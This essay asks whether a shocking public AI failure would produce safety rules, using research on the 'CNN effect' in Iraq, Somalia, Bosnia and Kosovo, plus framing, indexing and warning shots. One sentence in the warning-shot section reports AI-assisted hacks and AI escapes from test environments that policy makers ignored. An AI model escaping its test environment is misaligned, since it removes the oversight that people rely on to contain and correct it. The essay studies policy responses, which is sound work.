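# Would vivid public AI failures change safety policy? Evidence from televised humanitarian crises and from AI incidents so far

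## The claim that shocking news forces governments to act

Many people who work on AI policy expect safety rules to follow if an AI system fails badly in public. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told the Indian broadcaster NDTV that only a disaster on the scale of the 1986 Chernobyl nuclear accident would get world leaders to act on AI safety. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, the campaigner Andrea Miotti (2026) called on governments to ban the most powerful future systems now, without "waiting for another warning shot".

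Political scientists have tested a belief much like Russell's. In the 1990s many diplomats, journalists and scholars came to think that television pictures of famine and war were pushing Western governments, especially the United States, into military interventions abroad. They used the term "CNN effect", after the American news channel, for the claim that vivid, real-time news coverage causes governments to act, especially in humanitarian crises. Researchers then compared the coverage with governments' decisions, and their methods and mistakes can help us judge the same claim about AI.

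### Where the CNN effect came from

CNN became widely known during the Gulf War of 1991, when it broadcast live from inside Iraq. Officials had to plan their working day around its broadcasts. Richard Haass, then on the National Security Council staff, recalled that if Saddam Hussein was going to speak at four or five in the afternoon, the White House had to respond by five, or coverage on the American evening news would be a disaster.

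Livingston (1997), in *Clarifying the CNN Effect*, traced the idea to two changes that happened at the same time. New equipment let broadcasters go live from anywhere on Earth, and the end of the Cold War left the United States without an obvious rationale for its foreign policy. People also thought that anti-communism had tied reporters to officials, and that once the Cold War ended, reporters were freer to choose their own stories and to criticise. Robinson (1999), in *The CNN effect*, treated this view of journalism as a presumption, not a finding.

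During the Gulf War, the military kept reporters in escorted groups, and observers were impressed by how well a government could control the news. The belief that pictures could start an intervention took hold only after the war, when Western troops went to protect Kurdish refugees in northern Iraq and then to Somalia.

James Schlesinger, a former US defense secretary, made one of the best-known statements of this belief in *Quest For a Post-Cold War Foreign Policy* (1992). He wrote that "impulse and image" would determine policy wherever a government lacked established guideposts, and that sanctions or troops now followed the television cameras. He noted that people were also starving in Sudan and Mozambique, where there were no cameras, but Somalia and Bosnia drew the attention. The comparison is suggestive, but the cameras may have followed the politicians' attention rather than caused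 it.

George Kennan, the retired diplomat who had helped design America's Cold War strategy, reached a similar view in his diary on the day in December 1992 when US troops left for Somalia. Sharkey's *When Pictures Drive Foreign Policy* recounts that Kennan asked why Congress and the public had accepted President Bush's decision, and answered that it was mainly because of television. The encyclopedia *American Foreign Relations* quotes his description of the public's response as "an emotional reaction, not a thoughtful or deliberate one". Kennan's limited evidence concerned why people accepted the decision, not why Bush made it, but he conflated the two when he warned that popular emotion was taking control of policy. The CBS newsman Dan Rather disagreed in a letter to the New York Times, saying that crediting television with so much influence flattered the people who worked in it.

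Kennan and Schlesinger thought the CNN effect was bad for policy, while many people in humanitarian aid thought it was good and hoped to use it to bring help to neglected crises. Robinson observed that both camps assumed the effect was real.

### Three effects under one name

Livingston complained that writers switched between different ideas while using a single term. He distinguished three forms of influence, which can appear one after another in the same crisis.

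News coverage has an **agenda-setting effect** when it raises an issue's priority. Mid-level officials may handle a distant war as routine work until heavy coverage brings it to the president's attention. James Baker, secretary of state under George H. W. Bush, complained that television coverage had in this way turned the fighting in Yugoslavia into a crisis and left the Clinton administration to find something to do about it.

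The **accelerant effect** is the way news coverage shortens the time officials have to decide. In October 1962, President Kennedy had six days to weigh his options over Soviet missiles in Cuba before the public knew of them. Later presidents could hardly expect that much time. But the pressure is older than CNN. Lloyd Cutler, counsel to President Carter, found White House officials making "foreign policy on deadline", rushing to issue a statement or launch an initiative before the next newscast. Speed can also help. Coded messages between Moscow and Washington took six to eight hours in 1962, so the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev, who feared that an American attack was about to begin, sent his final message of the missile crisis over Radio Moscow.

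An **impediment effect** obstructs a policy already under way. It can work through emotion, when pictures of casualties weaken public support, or through the disclosure of information. During the Gulf War an American network reported an artillery duel between Iraqi forces and the 82nd Airborne Division. The Iraqis had previously seen that division only near the east coast, so the report could have revealed that American forces were massing far to the west, but Iraqi intelligence failed to use it.

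The distinction matters for AI because people who hope for a shocking incident usually think only of agenda-setting. An incident could also rush a government into a badly drafted rule, or hinder a government that was loosening its rules.

Livingston also argued that the size of any effect depends on what the government would have to do. He thought it highly unlikely that coverage alone could lead the United States into a conventional war, where failure has the most serious consequences. James Hoge, the editor of *Foreign Affairs*, similarly told him that television occasionally had a tactical effect, mostly on humanitarian questions, but no strategic effect.

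### Framing, indexing and focusing events

Two reports on the same disaster can put very different pressure on a government. Communication scholars call the difference **framing**. *Framing* (Entman, 1993) defines it as selecting some aspects of a situation and making them more salient to promote a particular definition of the problem, a cause, a moral judgement or a remedy. Under the Cold War frame, American news outlets treated a foreign civil war as a problem, named communist rebels as the cause, condemned them, and recommended US support for the other side.

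Entman took his clearest evidence of the power of framing from an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. They asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. One programme had a certain result, and the other was a gamble with the same average outcome. When the psychologists described the certain result as saving 200 people, 72 percent chose it. When they described the same result to other subjects as 400 people dying, 22 percent did. Choices in a laboratory are very different from decisions in a cabinet meeting, but the experiment shows that wording can reverse a majority's preference.

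Research on the CNN effect focuses most on critical and empathy framing, meaning coverage that faults the government for inaction and invites sympathy with the victims. Coverage without this framing may reduce the pressure on governments to act. Robinson cited a study of reporting on Liberia's civil war in the 1990s, which found that foreign journalists presented the war as a bizarre spectacle from the "Heart of Darkness". He judged that this eased the pressure on Western politicians. Reporters could likewise present an AI-assisted cyberattack as a story about criminals, a hostile state, a careless company or a dangerous technology, and only the last two would support the case for rules for AI developers.

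In 1990 Bennett, in *Toward a Theory of Press-State Relations in the United States*, proposed that news organisations "index" the range of opinions they carry to the range that officials express in mainstream government debate. Under **indexing**, criticism in the news grows when officials disagree and shrinks when they agree. Bennett tested the idea on four years of New York Times coverage of US funding for the Nicaraguan contras, a rebel army. He also recounted that after El Salvador elected an acceptable civilian president in 1984, Congress stopped arguing about the country and NBC nearly dropped it from the daily news, although many of its problems had not changed. When Bennett raised this at a breakfast meeting, the NBC anchor Tom Brokaw asked what the media were supposed to do once Congress had fallen silent.

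Students of domestic policy have their own term for a shock that draws attention to a problem. The political scientist John Kingdon coined **focusing event** in 1984, and Thomas Birkland later gave it a stricter definition. DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021), in *During Disaster*, set out Birkland's conditions:

- The event is sudden and relatively rare.
- It does harm, or reveals the possibility of future harm.
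- The harm falls, or could fall, on an identifiable place or community.
- Policy makers and the public learn of it at virtually the same time.

Birkland spoke of *potential* focusing events because nobody can know beforehand whether a disaster will hold attention. The Exxon Valdez oil spill broke a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. Many other disasters have produced a burst of news and little else. DeLeo and colleagues point to research suggesting that single events seldom lead to new policy, which tends to follow accumulated experience of a problem. The requirement that everyone learns of the event at the same time fits AI poorly, because the first people to know of a failure are often employees of the company that built the system.

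### Why coverage and policy can rise together

If coverage of a famine increases through the autumn and troops arrive in December, the coverage may have led the government to send them, but there are at least three other explanations.

The famine may have caused both the news coverage and the aid. Reporters travel to a country because thousands of people are dying there, and governments send food for the same reason, based on reports from embassies and aid agencies. Coverage and aid would then increase together even if no official watched the news.

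Severity alone explains coverage poorly. Livingston counted mentions of thirteen humanitarian emergencies in five American news organisations between January 1995 and May 1996. Bosnia had about 3.7 million people at risk, and Afghanistan and Sudan had about 4 million each. CNN mentioned Bosnia 3,062 times, Afghanistan 57 times and Sudan 54 times. Livingston concluded that coverage tends to follow US troops and that official action typically triggers coverage, which is the reverse of the claim that news forces governments to act.

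Officials also feed stories to the press on purpose. An agency that cannot get the attention of the White House may brief reporters, take them to the scene and use the coverage to press its case, a technique that Livingston called a "tried and true practice of bureaucratic politics". Livingston saw no CNN effect when officials set the news agenda, because journalists were carrying a message from one part of the government to another. Robinson replied that this shows who controlled the news, but not whether the news tipped the decision. Robinson's question is more useful for anyone who wants to know whether publicity works, whoever arranged it. But Livingston's point limits how far the lesson applies, since this kind of publicity needs allies inside the government from the start.

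Under indexing, a divided government gives reporters critics to quote, so coverage turns hostile. A divided government is also more likely to change its policy, so hostile coverage and policy change can occur together even if the coverage contributes little. Robinson later built a model around whether governments are undecided or decided, and its main tests are Bosnia and Kosovo.

Two tests help to distinguish these explanations. One is whether the coverage came before the decision. If the decision came first, the coverage did not cause it, though it may have helped to keep the policy going. This test requires dated counts of news stories and a dated record of decisions, including those that officials made in private. Even if the coverage came first, the order alone does not show that it caused the decision. The test can also miss the influence of coverage, because politicians sometimes act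 on coverage that they expect.

The other is the counterfactual, or **what would have happened without the coverage**. Nobody can observe this, so researchers look at similar crises that reporters ignored, examine what the government was already planning, and ask whether it had another reason to act, such as the needs of an ally. They also interview the people who decided, but officials who say television forced them to act have a motive for saying so. Johanna Neuman, who covered diplomacy for USA Today, told Sharkey that policy makers were too quick to blame pictures for what was really a failure of leadership.

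Interviews have another weakness, which Robinson found in the books that relied on them. The journalist Warren Strobel wrote in one place that there was little evidence of the media pushing governments into interventions, and in another that the media "can exert strong influence" on policy. Robinson addressed this by separating the immediate cause of a decision from the underlying one. A long-standing obligation or interest may explain why a government was willing to act, while coverage explains why it acted that week. Similarly, when a legislature passes an AI law soon after an incident, researchers can check how long the bill had been waiting and how many votes it had before the incident.

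### Warning shots and levels of response

In AI policy, the hoped-for shock is usually called a **warning shot**, but people use the term loosely. The explainer *What is a "warning shot"?* describes it as a dangerous event that sparks concern about advanced AI and may inspire strong measures, and notes that some people count any AI-caused event that inspires concern. It also says the COVID-19 pandemic might count as a warning shot about biological risks, which is a very loose use of "warning". *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, defines warning shots as events that could persuade people who are still waiting for evidence of the danger, and calls one *successful* only if it leads to effective action.

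A warning shot here means an AI incident that shows a serious danger without itself being a catastrophe, whether or not anyone responds. A definition that required concern or action would leave out the incidents nobody heeded, and warning shots would seem to work better than they do. The August 2026 essay *What Makes a Warning Shot?* is about such unheeded incidents. It counts a run of AI-assisted hacks and escapes from test environments over nine months, nearly all of which policy makers had ignored. People who worry about AI disagree about whether warning shots help at all.

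"Policy changed" is just as vague. A newspaper could run the headline "government acts" when a minister expresses alarm or when a legislature passes a law with fines. The table sets out six levels of response, as they apply to a company that develops AI.

| Level of response | What the government does | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | Officials express concern or condemn the company | Nothing |
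| Inquiry | Officials or legislators hold a hearing, ask for a briefing or demand records | Answer, while its products can stay as they are |
| Voluntary commitment | The government obtains a promise, for example of outside testing | Keep the promise, or drop it without legal penalty |
| Bill introduced | A legislator puts forward a draft law | Nothing, unless the bill passes |
| Use of existing legal powers | An agency applies a law already in force, such as consumer-protection or export-control law | Comply in the matter at hand |
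| New binding rule | A new law or regulation takes effect | Comply from then on, or face penalties |

A government can skip levels, and reaching a higher level does not necessarily take longer. For example, an agency may use an existing power within days, while a bill can remain pending for years.

Humanitarian interventions also fit the table, though less neatly. A president who sends aircraft or soldiers abroad is normally using powers the office already has, so even a large military operation counts as the use of existing legal powers. Research on the CNN effect is therefore quite informative about what makes leaders use their authority, but much less so about what makes legislatures pass laws. Nuclear accidents and mass shootings are closer comparisons for lawmaking.

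Even a new law can change little. DeLeo and colleagues warn that many laws passed after disasters only give more money to existing programmes, with no check on whether those programmes work. Here, a **binding rule** therefore means a law or regulation that is in force and that developers can be penalised for breaking. A law that funds a study of AI risks would not qualify, however soon after an incident it passed.

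## Northern Iraq 1991 and Somalia 1992: interventions credited to television

People who believed in the CNN effect usually cited two interventions: the protection of Kurdish refugees in northern Iraq in 1991 and the landing of American troops in Somalia in December 1992. In both cases, distressing pictures appeared on television and Western soldiers went in. But when researchers checked the dates and asked officials what had worried them, the evidence that television had prompted the interventions looked uncertain for Iraq and weak for Somalia.

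### The Kurdish refugees

In March 1991, shortly after the Gulf War, Saddam Hussein's surviving forces crushed a Shiite rebellion in southern Iraq and then a Kurdish rebellion in the north. Kurdish families fled towards Turkey. In Operation Provide Comfort, the United States and its allies sent troops to protect the refugees and created safe havens for them inside Iraq. Sharkey gave the popular explanation that President Bush acted because pictures of killed and wounded Kurdish women and children had upset the American public.

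The British sociologist Martin Shaw made a more careful argument for the same view. He examined the news bulletins, which became steadily more critical of Western inaction. Reporters showed the refugees' suffering and their faith in Western leaders, and contrasted both with those leaders' evasions. Shaw concluded that this coverage created a challenge the leaders could not ignore and caused the proposal for safe havens. Robinson thought this plausible but unconvincing, because Shaw had studied the news closely but said very little about the people who made the decision.

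Two of those people gave Livingston a different account. Brent Scowcroft, Bush's national security adviser, said that he and his colleagues were "quite cynical" about the influence of the media, which they considered too fickle to matter. By his account, they acted because of Turkey, a NATO member that had been a staunch ally in the war. Turkey was fighting a long guerrilla war against Kurds in its own east, and its government dreaded thousands more settling near the border. James Baker, the secretary of state, agreed that once the refugees had gone into Turkey it was important to get them back to Iraq.

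Gruesome pictures had already come out of northern Iraq during the rebellion, but the US government let the rebellion fail anyway. Baker confirmed that the policy then was to stay out, whatever the pictures showed. The policy changed after the refugees became a problem for Turkey. The operation also suited the Turkish government because it returned the Kurds to their own towns and villages.

This comparison is imperfect because, by Shaw's account, the coverage was growing more hostile as the refugee crisis developed. Scowcroft and Baker also had a reason to present themselves as weighing alliances rather than reacting to the evening news. Scowcroft did not rule out television's influence, saying he didn't know what the response would have been with "just television pictures". Turkey's fears were probably enough to explain the policy, though the coverage may have made it come sooner.

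### Somalia: what came first

Somalia's dictator, Mohammed Siad Barre, fled the capital, Mogadishu, in January 1991. Rival clans then fought over the country during a severe drought, and armed gangs stole food because it had become a form of money. By 1992 about 300,000 people had died.

Several researchers have compared the dates of news coverage with the dates of official decisions. Livingston and Eachus (1995) published daily story counts. Mermin (1997) studied the three big television networks, and Graybill (2004) summarised his findings in *CNN Made Me Do (Not Do) It*. Robinson (2000) measured coverage just before and after the decision to send troops in *The News Media and Intervention*. The table combines their results.

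| Date | What officials and politicians did | American news coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | US aid agencies shipped about 12,000 tons of food | The press had not yet taken up the famine |
| January to June 1992 | The UN called for a ceasefire and agreed in principle to send a security force | Three full stories on the three networks; eight CNN reports in two weeks of May |
| 22 July to 13 August | Senators criticised the administration; both houses of Congress passed resolutions | Three full network stories |
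| 14 August | Bush announced an airlift of food, which he had approved on 12 August | Network coverage rose about fivefold almost overnight |
| Mid-September to 8 November | The presidential election campaign took over | 250 seconds in total on the three networks |
| 9 to 24 November | Members of Congress held press conferences calling for action | Four full network stories |
| 25 November | Bush decided to send troops | In the three weeks before: 0.8 articles a day in two newspapers combined, and 3 minutes 30 seconds on CBS evening news |
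| 25 November to 9 December | The UN authorised the force, and the first troops landed on 9 December | 9 articles a day in the same newspapers, and 131 minutes 40 seconds on CBS |

In the three weeks before Bush decided to send troops, Somalia reached the front pages of the Washington Post and the New York Times only twice. CBS gave it an average of ten seconds a day before the decision and about nine minutes a day afterwards. Robinson had expected Somalia to be an easy case for the CNN effect, since even sceptical researchers assumed that coverage had helped bring about the intervention. He concluded instead that the coverage had followed the decision and helped Bush win support for it.

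Livingston overstated his case when he wrote that it was difficult to see how the media could have caused US policy in Somalia at all. His counts show that most of the coverage came after official action, but a small amount of coverage can matter if the right people see it. The airlift and the troop deployment were also very different decisions, and the case for some media influence is stronger for the airlift.

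### How Somalia got onto television

Before the airlift, the networks ran three full stories in just over three weeks, all showing starving children. Mermin found that each story closely followed a development in Washington. The coverage was far less frequent than the scholar Bernard Cohen later suggested when he claimed that television had focused on these children "daily" and compelled the government to intervene.

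On 22 July, just back from a fact-finding trip, Senator Nancy Kassebaum told a House committee that she strongly supported sending a UN security force to Somalia. She was the senior Republican on the Senate's Africa subcommittee. The Bush administration opposed sending a force before a ceasefire. *Working Case Study* (2020), published by the Washington think tank CNAS, recounts that she appeared on a television news programme that evening and that ABC ran a long report on Somalia. Paul Simon, the Democrat who chaired the subcommittee, backed her and said he didn't want to wait for a Democratic administration.

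The CBS story of 31 July came after Senator Edward Kennedy had asked why the United States was not acting in Somalia as it was in Yugoslavia, and after the White House spokesman had called for urgent international attention. Both houses of Congress had passed resolutions by the time ABC ran its story on 13 August. Bush had approved the airlift the day before ABC's story, in a meeting with his senior advisers. The White House announced the airlift on 14 August, which is why the ABC story looks like the best evidence for the CNN effect.

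Mermin also found that the networks described the famine as a disaster the United States could do something about, and that politicians in Washington had been saying so before the networks did.

Some of the push for a larger American role came from inside the administration. The Office of Foreign Disaster Assistance, the government's relief office, wanted one but could not persuade the White House. Livingston and Eachus concluded that the office and its allies in Congress and the State Department had used the press to reach senior officials. James Kunder, who headed the office, travelled to Somalia with Kassebaum. According to CNAS, Andrew Natsios, the administration's coordinator for aid to Somalia, openly supplied questions to his contacts in Congress. The Defense Department strongly opposed a larger role at the time, so one part of the government was in effect helping Congress to criticise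 another.

Mermin allowed one possible exception. CNN's eight reports in May aired before Kassebaum and Simon spoke out and may have influenced them, in which case television contributed at an early stage. But an earlier broadcast shows that pictures had little effect without political backing. In January the ABC programme *Nightline* devoted an edition to Somalia, and its presenter, Ted Koppel, warned viewers that the video was very disturbing. Livingston and Eachus found no evidence that senior policy makers changed anything in response. The comparison is imperfect because the famine was worse by July, but by then reporters could also quote senators on what the government should do. An AI incident may likewise need someone in Congress to call for a response, as Kassebaum did, before it changes policy.

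Once the airlift was under discussion, publicity clearly mattered to the White House. *The Effort to Save Somalia* (Poole 2005), an official history of the military's Joint Staff, describes an interagency meeting on 12 August at which a National Security Council spokesman said the White House wanted to be seen taking a leading role. Whenever officials began to talk about limits, the State Department official chairing the meeting interrupted with "Remember, people are dying." The Joint Staff's planners lost the argument that truck convoys would be cheaper and more efficient than a military airlift. Officials expected sixty days of the airlift to cost only about $9.5 million, although the estimate had reached $30 million by mid-September. Coverage and congressional pressure could plausibly bring about a small and fairly safe operation like this one.

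### Why the troops went

The airlift did not stop the famine. Aircraft delivered food to distribution points, where gangs stole it. The UN had sent 500 Pakistani soldiers to guard relief supplies, but the militia leader Mohammed Farah Aideed would not let them protect the port or the convoys. On 16 November a UN envoy reported that perhaps no more than a fifth of relief supplies reached the people who needed them.

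The military had resisted sending ground troops since August. On 21 November, Admiral David Jeremiah, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, "shocked" an interagency committee by announcing that the armed forces could do the job with 30,000 troops. Bush agreed within four days.

CNAS found no single reason for this reversal. Scowcroft said that Bush, who had just lost the election, was worried about his legacy. Aid organisations and the UN secretary-general were criticising him. Bush and General Colin Powell, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, had met Bill Clinton on 18 and 19 November and may have concluded that Clinton would intervene somewhere in any case. Powell thought Somalia more manageable than Bosnia. Members of Congress were also pressing for action again. A large delegation led by Representative John Lewis had visited Somalia and briefed the press, which led to long reports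 on the three networks on 18 and 21 November. These reports came before the decision, but politicians had prompted them, as they had in July.

Poole, by contrast, wrote that press images of famine "provoked" the intervention and that graphic accounts of starvation "drove policy". His history draws mainly on Joint Staff files and interviews, so it deserves some weight, at least as evidence of what officers believed. However, his detailed account of November is mostly about stolen food, stranded peacekeepers and confusion at the UN. Officers who had opposed the mission may also have found it natural to blame television for it.

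A better argument for Poole's view is that television could have had a delayed effect. Robinson counted only the three weeks before the decision, but the networks had given Somalia 55 minutes between mid-August and mid-September, and officials had not forgotten those pictures by November. Robinson's counts can't rule this out, but they do make it hard to believe that a surge of coverage forced Bush to act, because there was no surge at the time.

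According to a popular anecdote, Bush saw pictures of starving children on television and decided he had to act. *The Western Media and Africa* quotes Lawrence Eagleburger, who was acting secretary of state in November, as saying that television had a great deal to do with Bush's decision. But Eagleburger also spoke of intense pressure from a few members of Congress, "particularly my good friend, Senator Nancy Kassebaum". Bush later acknowledged that congressional views had influenced him.

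Bush's best-documented emotional reaction was to a cable that Smith Hempstone, the US ambassador to Kenya, sent in July describing the famine in the refugee camps. Graybill records that Bush wrote in the margin, "This is very, very upsetting. I want more information." He may well have felt the same about the television pictures. But he was upset in July and did not send troops until late November, so his feelings alone can't explain the decision. By then the airlift had failed, the election was over and the Joint Staff had changed its advice.

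Coverage was much more useful to Bush after he had decided to intervene. Richard Boucher, a former State Department spokesman, said that officials did not have to spend as much time arguing for it. When the first troops came ashore on 9 December, the networks' star presenters were waiting. McSweeney (2011), in *The CNN Effect and Somalia*, notes that the television lights gave away the Marines' positions and interfered with their night-vision equipment.

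### Mogadishu, October 1993

The American-led force got food moving and handed control to a UN mission in May 1993. In June Aideed's militia killed 24 Pakistani peacekeepers, and American special forces later joined the hunt for him. On 3 October they raided a building in Mogadishu, and Somali fighters shot down two of their helicopters. Eighteen American soldiers died and 84 were wounded. Within a day, viewers in the United States saw a crowd dragging a dead American through the streets and the bruised face of a captured pilot, Michael Durant. On 7 October President Clinton announced that nearly all US troops would leave by 31 March 1994.

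Many writers have said that the pictures drove the Americans out. This would be an impediment effect in Livingston's terms. The sequence fits, with only three days between the pictures and the announcement. But the policy was in trouble before the battle:

- McSweeney cites polls in which approval of the American presence fell from 81 percent in January to 49 percent by the end of September.
- On 25 September Somalis shot down a helicopter and killed three American soldiers. American reporters had left the city, so there were no pictures of the crowd celebrating around the wreck. Members of Congress still renewed their calls for immediate withdrawal.
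- On 29 September the Senate passed a non-binding resolution asking Clinton to seek authorisation from Congress for the deployment to continue.
- On 30 September, his last day in office, Powell told Clinton that the situation was unraveling and that all US and UN troops should leave.

Withdrawal by the spring was already a serious option when the pictures arrived, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they produced it. Poole reports that on 1 October, two days before the battle, an admiral asked Joint Staff officers for a new strategy paper, which they finished just as news of the fighting reached Washington. The paper recommended withdrawing most US forces by 31 March 1994, the date Clinton announced four days later. It was only a recommendation, however, and Poole found no sign that the government had firmly changed course before the battle.

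The pictures affected the politicians. Senator Phil Gramm said that the people dragging American bodies "don't look very hungry to the people of Texas". But the pilot's capture made it harder to leave at once. Senator Robert Dole said that Congress would have voted to get out that day if Somalis had not been holding hostages.

It is less clear that the pictures turned the public against the mission. McSweeney cites an analysis of sixteen polls in which 60 percent demanded immediate withdrawal. Dauber's *The Shots Seen 'Round the World* (2001) cites the researchers Steven Kull and Clay Ramsey, who found that only a minority wanted this. In three polls they collected, between 55 and 61 percent favoured sending more troops, and in one of them 75 percent supported a major attack on Aideed if negotiations failed to free the prisoners. About ten days later, support for immediate withdrawal had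 dropped by 13 points. Perhaps many people wanted both to retaliate and to withdraw, and their answers depended on which question they were asked.

Kull and Ramsey also found that most Americans thought other people were more eager to leave than they were. Dauber argues that politicians and commentators made the same mistake, assuming that the pictures had turned the country against the mission and acting on that assumption. She thinks a president who demanded retaliation could probably have won public support. Her argument is speculative because Clinton never tried this, but if she is right, images can change policy without first changing public opinion.

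The casualties seem to have mattered more than the images. Congress and the military were already giving up on the Somalia policy, and the three unphotographed deaths in September had also brought calls for withdrawal. But Clinton set a deadline for withdrawal only after the eighteen deaths that came with pictures, and he did so within four days. Nobody can say how he would have reacted to eighteen deaths without pictures. He might have made much the same decision more slowly.

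### The directive that followed

In May 1994 the Clinton administration issued Presidential Decision Directive 25, usually called PDD-25, which made it harder to use US forces for humanitarian relief. Livingston lists among its conditions:

- a clear statement of the American interests at stake
- the approval of Congress
- available funding
- a fixed date for withdrawal
- an agreed command structure

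Livingston connected the directive to the events in Somalia in 1993. The directive's conditions match the complaints about that mission, which had shifted from delivering food to hunting Aideed with no agreed end. A presidential directive is weaker than a law because it binds only the president's own officials and a later president can replace it. But this one was a written policy for future crises, whereas the famine had led only to particular operations that Bush ordered under powers he already had.

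The administration first applied PDD-25 to Rwanda, where a genocide had begun in April 1994. Mogadishu also influenced decisions informally. Dauber quotes a Pentagon official who said an invasion of Haiti had "too much of a Mogadishu possibility".

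## Bosnia 1995 and Kosovo 1999: undecided and decided governments

When the pictures from Mogadishu appeared, the American government was already looking for a way out of Somalia. Several researchers who interviewed officials in the 1990s suspected that television generally moved governments that had no settled policy and had little effect on those that did. Robinson cited a similar remark by Kofi Annan, the future UN secretary-general, who said that television has little impact on a government with a clear policy, while one that has not thought its policy through must "do something or face a public relations disaster".

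Robinson turned the idea into a model and tested it on two wars in the former Yugoslavia. In July 1995 the Clinton administration was undecided about Bosnia, and heavy coverage preceded a threat of air strikes. In the spring of 1999 the administration had decided on an air campaign over Kosovo, and it did not send ground troops despite even heavier coverage.

### The policy-media interaction model

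Under Robinson's **policy-media interaction model**, news coverage changes a government's policy only when two conditions are both met. The first is **policy uncertainty**, meaning that the government has no policy on the issue or is divided over it (the opposite is policy certainty). The second is extensive coverage with critical and empathy framing. By "extensive" Robinson meant front-page stories and headline television news for several days. A single shocking report might make an official somewhat more willing to act, but Robinson wanted to know whether coverage could compel a government to act by damaging its image.

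Robinson measured coverage as he had for Somalia, in the Washington Post, the New York Times and CBS evening news, and also examined the words journalists used to describe the victims and Western policy. He judged policy certainty by whether officials stated a consistent position or were still debating what to do. He then compared his results with other accounts of the decision to check whether officials had acted for reasons unrelated to the coverage.

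Earlier researchers had reached very different conclusions, partly because they defined uncertainty differently. The British journalist Nik Gowing looked for moments of panic, when an unexpected story left politicians with no idea how to respond, and concluded that the media rarely had an effect. Martin Shaw, who credited television with the safe havens in northern Iraq, regarded the whole period after the Cold War as uncertain and found a much larger effect.

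In the model, officials who agree on a policy have a case to put to journalists, and when criticism grows they hold more briefings and argue harder. Officials without an agreed policy have little to say in their defence, so journalists can more easily present inaction as a failure and press for a particular remedy. These officials may then act because the public is angry or because they fear it soon will be.

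Bennett had already explained, with his idea of indexing, why critical coverage appears when officials disagree. Robinson added that journalists may also favour one side, which helps the officials on that side win.

| Government | Coverage | What the model predicts | Robinson's case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undecided | Extensive, critical and sympathetic to victims | Coverage can change policy | Bosnia, July 1995 |
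| Undecided | Slight, distant or uncritical | Little pressure; any change of policy has another cause | None |
| Decided | Extensive, critical and sympathetic to victims | Officials keep their policy and work harder to sell it | Kosovo, April 1999 |
| Decided | Supportive | Coverage follows the decision and builds support for it | Somalia, from 25 November 1992 |

### Srebrenica and the threat over Gorazde

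Bosnia had been at war since 1992. The UN had declared several besieged towns "safe areas" and stationed lightly armed peacekeepers there. On 11 July 1995 the Bosnian Serb army captured Srebrenica, one of these towns, and over the following days murdered more than 8,000 men and boys. The scale of the killing became known only later, and reports in the first week were mostly about refugees whom the peacekeepers had failed to protect.

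From 11 to 18 July the two newspapers averaged eight articles a day, about ten times as many as in the weeks before Bush sent troops to Somalia. CBS led its evening news with Srebrenica from 11 to 14 July. Journalists sympathised with the refugees and described Western policy as "doing too little too late" and "one humiliation after another".

Meanwhile the administration was debating whether to use force if the Serbs attacked another safe area, particularly Gorazde. On 23 July, twelve days after Srebrenica fell, the United States threatened air strikes to protect the town. Both of Robinson's conditions were present, and this time the coverage came before the decision.

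Robinson had expected Bosnia to be a hard case for the CNN effect, because the threat already had a good explanation. On this view, Clinton acted to save the UN mission from collapse. He had promised that American troops would help the peacekeepers leave if necessary, so a collapse could have drawn Americans into the war on the ground.

Robinson answered that other accounts of the decision also gave the coverage a role, including one by Richard Holbrooke, the American diplomat who later negotiated the peace. But Holbrooke was also his source for the UN explanation, so both explanations may well be true. The fall of Srebrenica both discredited the peacekeepers and caused the hostile coverage, so the effects of the two are very hard to separate. Robinson concluded that the coverage was "likely to have been a key factor". The timing is consistent with this, but his counts can't show that Clinton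 would have left Gorazde undefended if the press had paid less attention.

### Kosovo during the bombing

In 1999 Kosovo was a mostly ethnic Albanian province of Serbia, which together with Montenegro made up Yugoslavia. On 24 March NATO began bombing Yugoslavia to make its president, Slobodan Milošević, accept American demands over Kosovo. Serbian forces then expelled Albanians faster, and television showed desperate families in refugee camps.

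The bombing was not designed to protect the Albanians directly, so Robinson treated this phase of the war as a case of non-intervention. He asked whether the coverage could push Clinton into protecting them with ground troops or close air support.

Between 1 April and 26 May the two newspapers ran more than 1,000 articles on Kosovo, about 18 a day, and the war topped the CBS evening news almost every night. The newspapers sympathised with the refugees throughout. In April they were also critical overall, because many people in Washington doubted that bombing alone could reverse the expulsions.

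Late that month Senator John McCain tried to use a vote in Congress to force a ground war. Clinton still maintained that the air war was working and that there would be no invasion. He did not even authorise the use of attack helicopters that NATO's commander, Wesley Clark, had requested. McCain's attempt failed, and the newspapers then became less critical, much as indexing would predict.

In both wars, newspapers gave the victims heavy and sympathetic coverage and criticised Western policy, but only the undecided government changed its policy. Robinson concluded that policy certainty is the stronger of his two variables. He considered critical coverage necessary for the media to change a policy, but not enough when a government has made up its mind.

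The contrast is less clear than this suggests. Robinson noted from the start that CBS's coverage was mixed on a ground war, and he acknowledged that more critical television coverage might have forced a change. In his 2002 book on the CNN effect, he reported that CNN had, if anything, supported the government's policy, and he called the media pressure for a ground war "at best ambiguous". Alexander Vershbow, the US ambassador to NATO during the war, also told him that the CNN effect was "marginal" in this period. Clinton may have resisted a ground war because his policy was already decided, or because television coverage was fairly uncritical.

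### Cheap and costly responses

Robinson also concluded from his cases that news coverage can push a government into using its aircraft, but not into sending soldiers to fight on the ground. In *Media as a Driving Force in International Politics* (2013), he explained that politicians who feel pressure to act also know that the public and the press may turn on them when soldiers die, which he called the "body-bag effect". Television can therefore discourage the same intervention that it seems to encourage. Decisions to send ground troops also involve strategic interests, such as Turkey's security in 1991, that matter more to a government than brief bad press.

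Gowing, who interviewed officials, also found that coverage seldom changed a government's overall strategy. It more often affected tactical decisions, such as limited air strikes on Serb artillery in Bosnia. Most often it led to a **cosmetic response**, a visible but minor measure that relieves pressure for a larger one. One example was flying small numbers of injured children out of a war zone. Gowing thought politicians chose such measures deliberately to avoid more serious intervention.

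He also counted the creation of Bosnia's safe areas among the tactical decisions that coverage could influence. If he was right, Srebrenica shows how badly a limited measure can turn out. Governments under pressure promised to protect the town without committing the forces to do it.

Robinson thought that media influence increases as the risk and cost of a response fall. He accepted Livingston's view that coverage probably influenced the decision to send American troops to Zaire in 1994 to supply refugees with food and water rather than fight. He thought coverage and policy were even more closely related in foreign aid, where other researchers have studied the relationship statistically.

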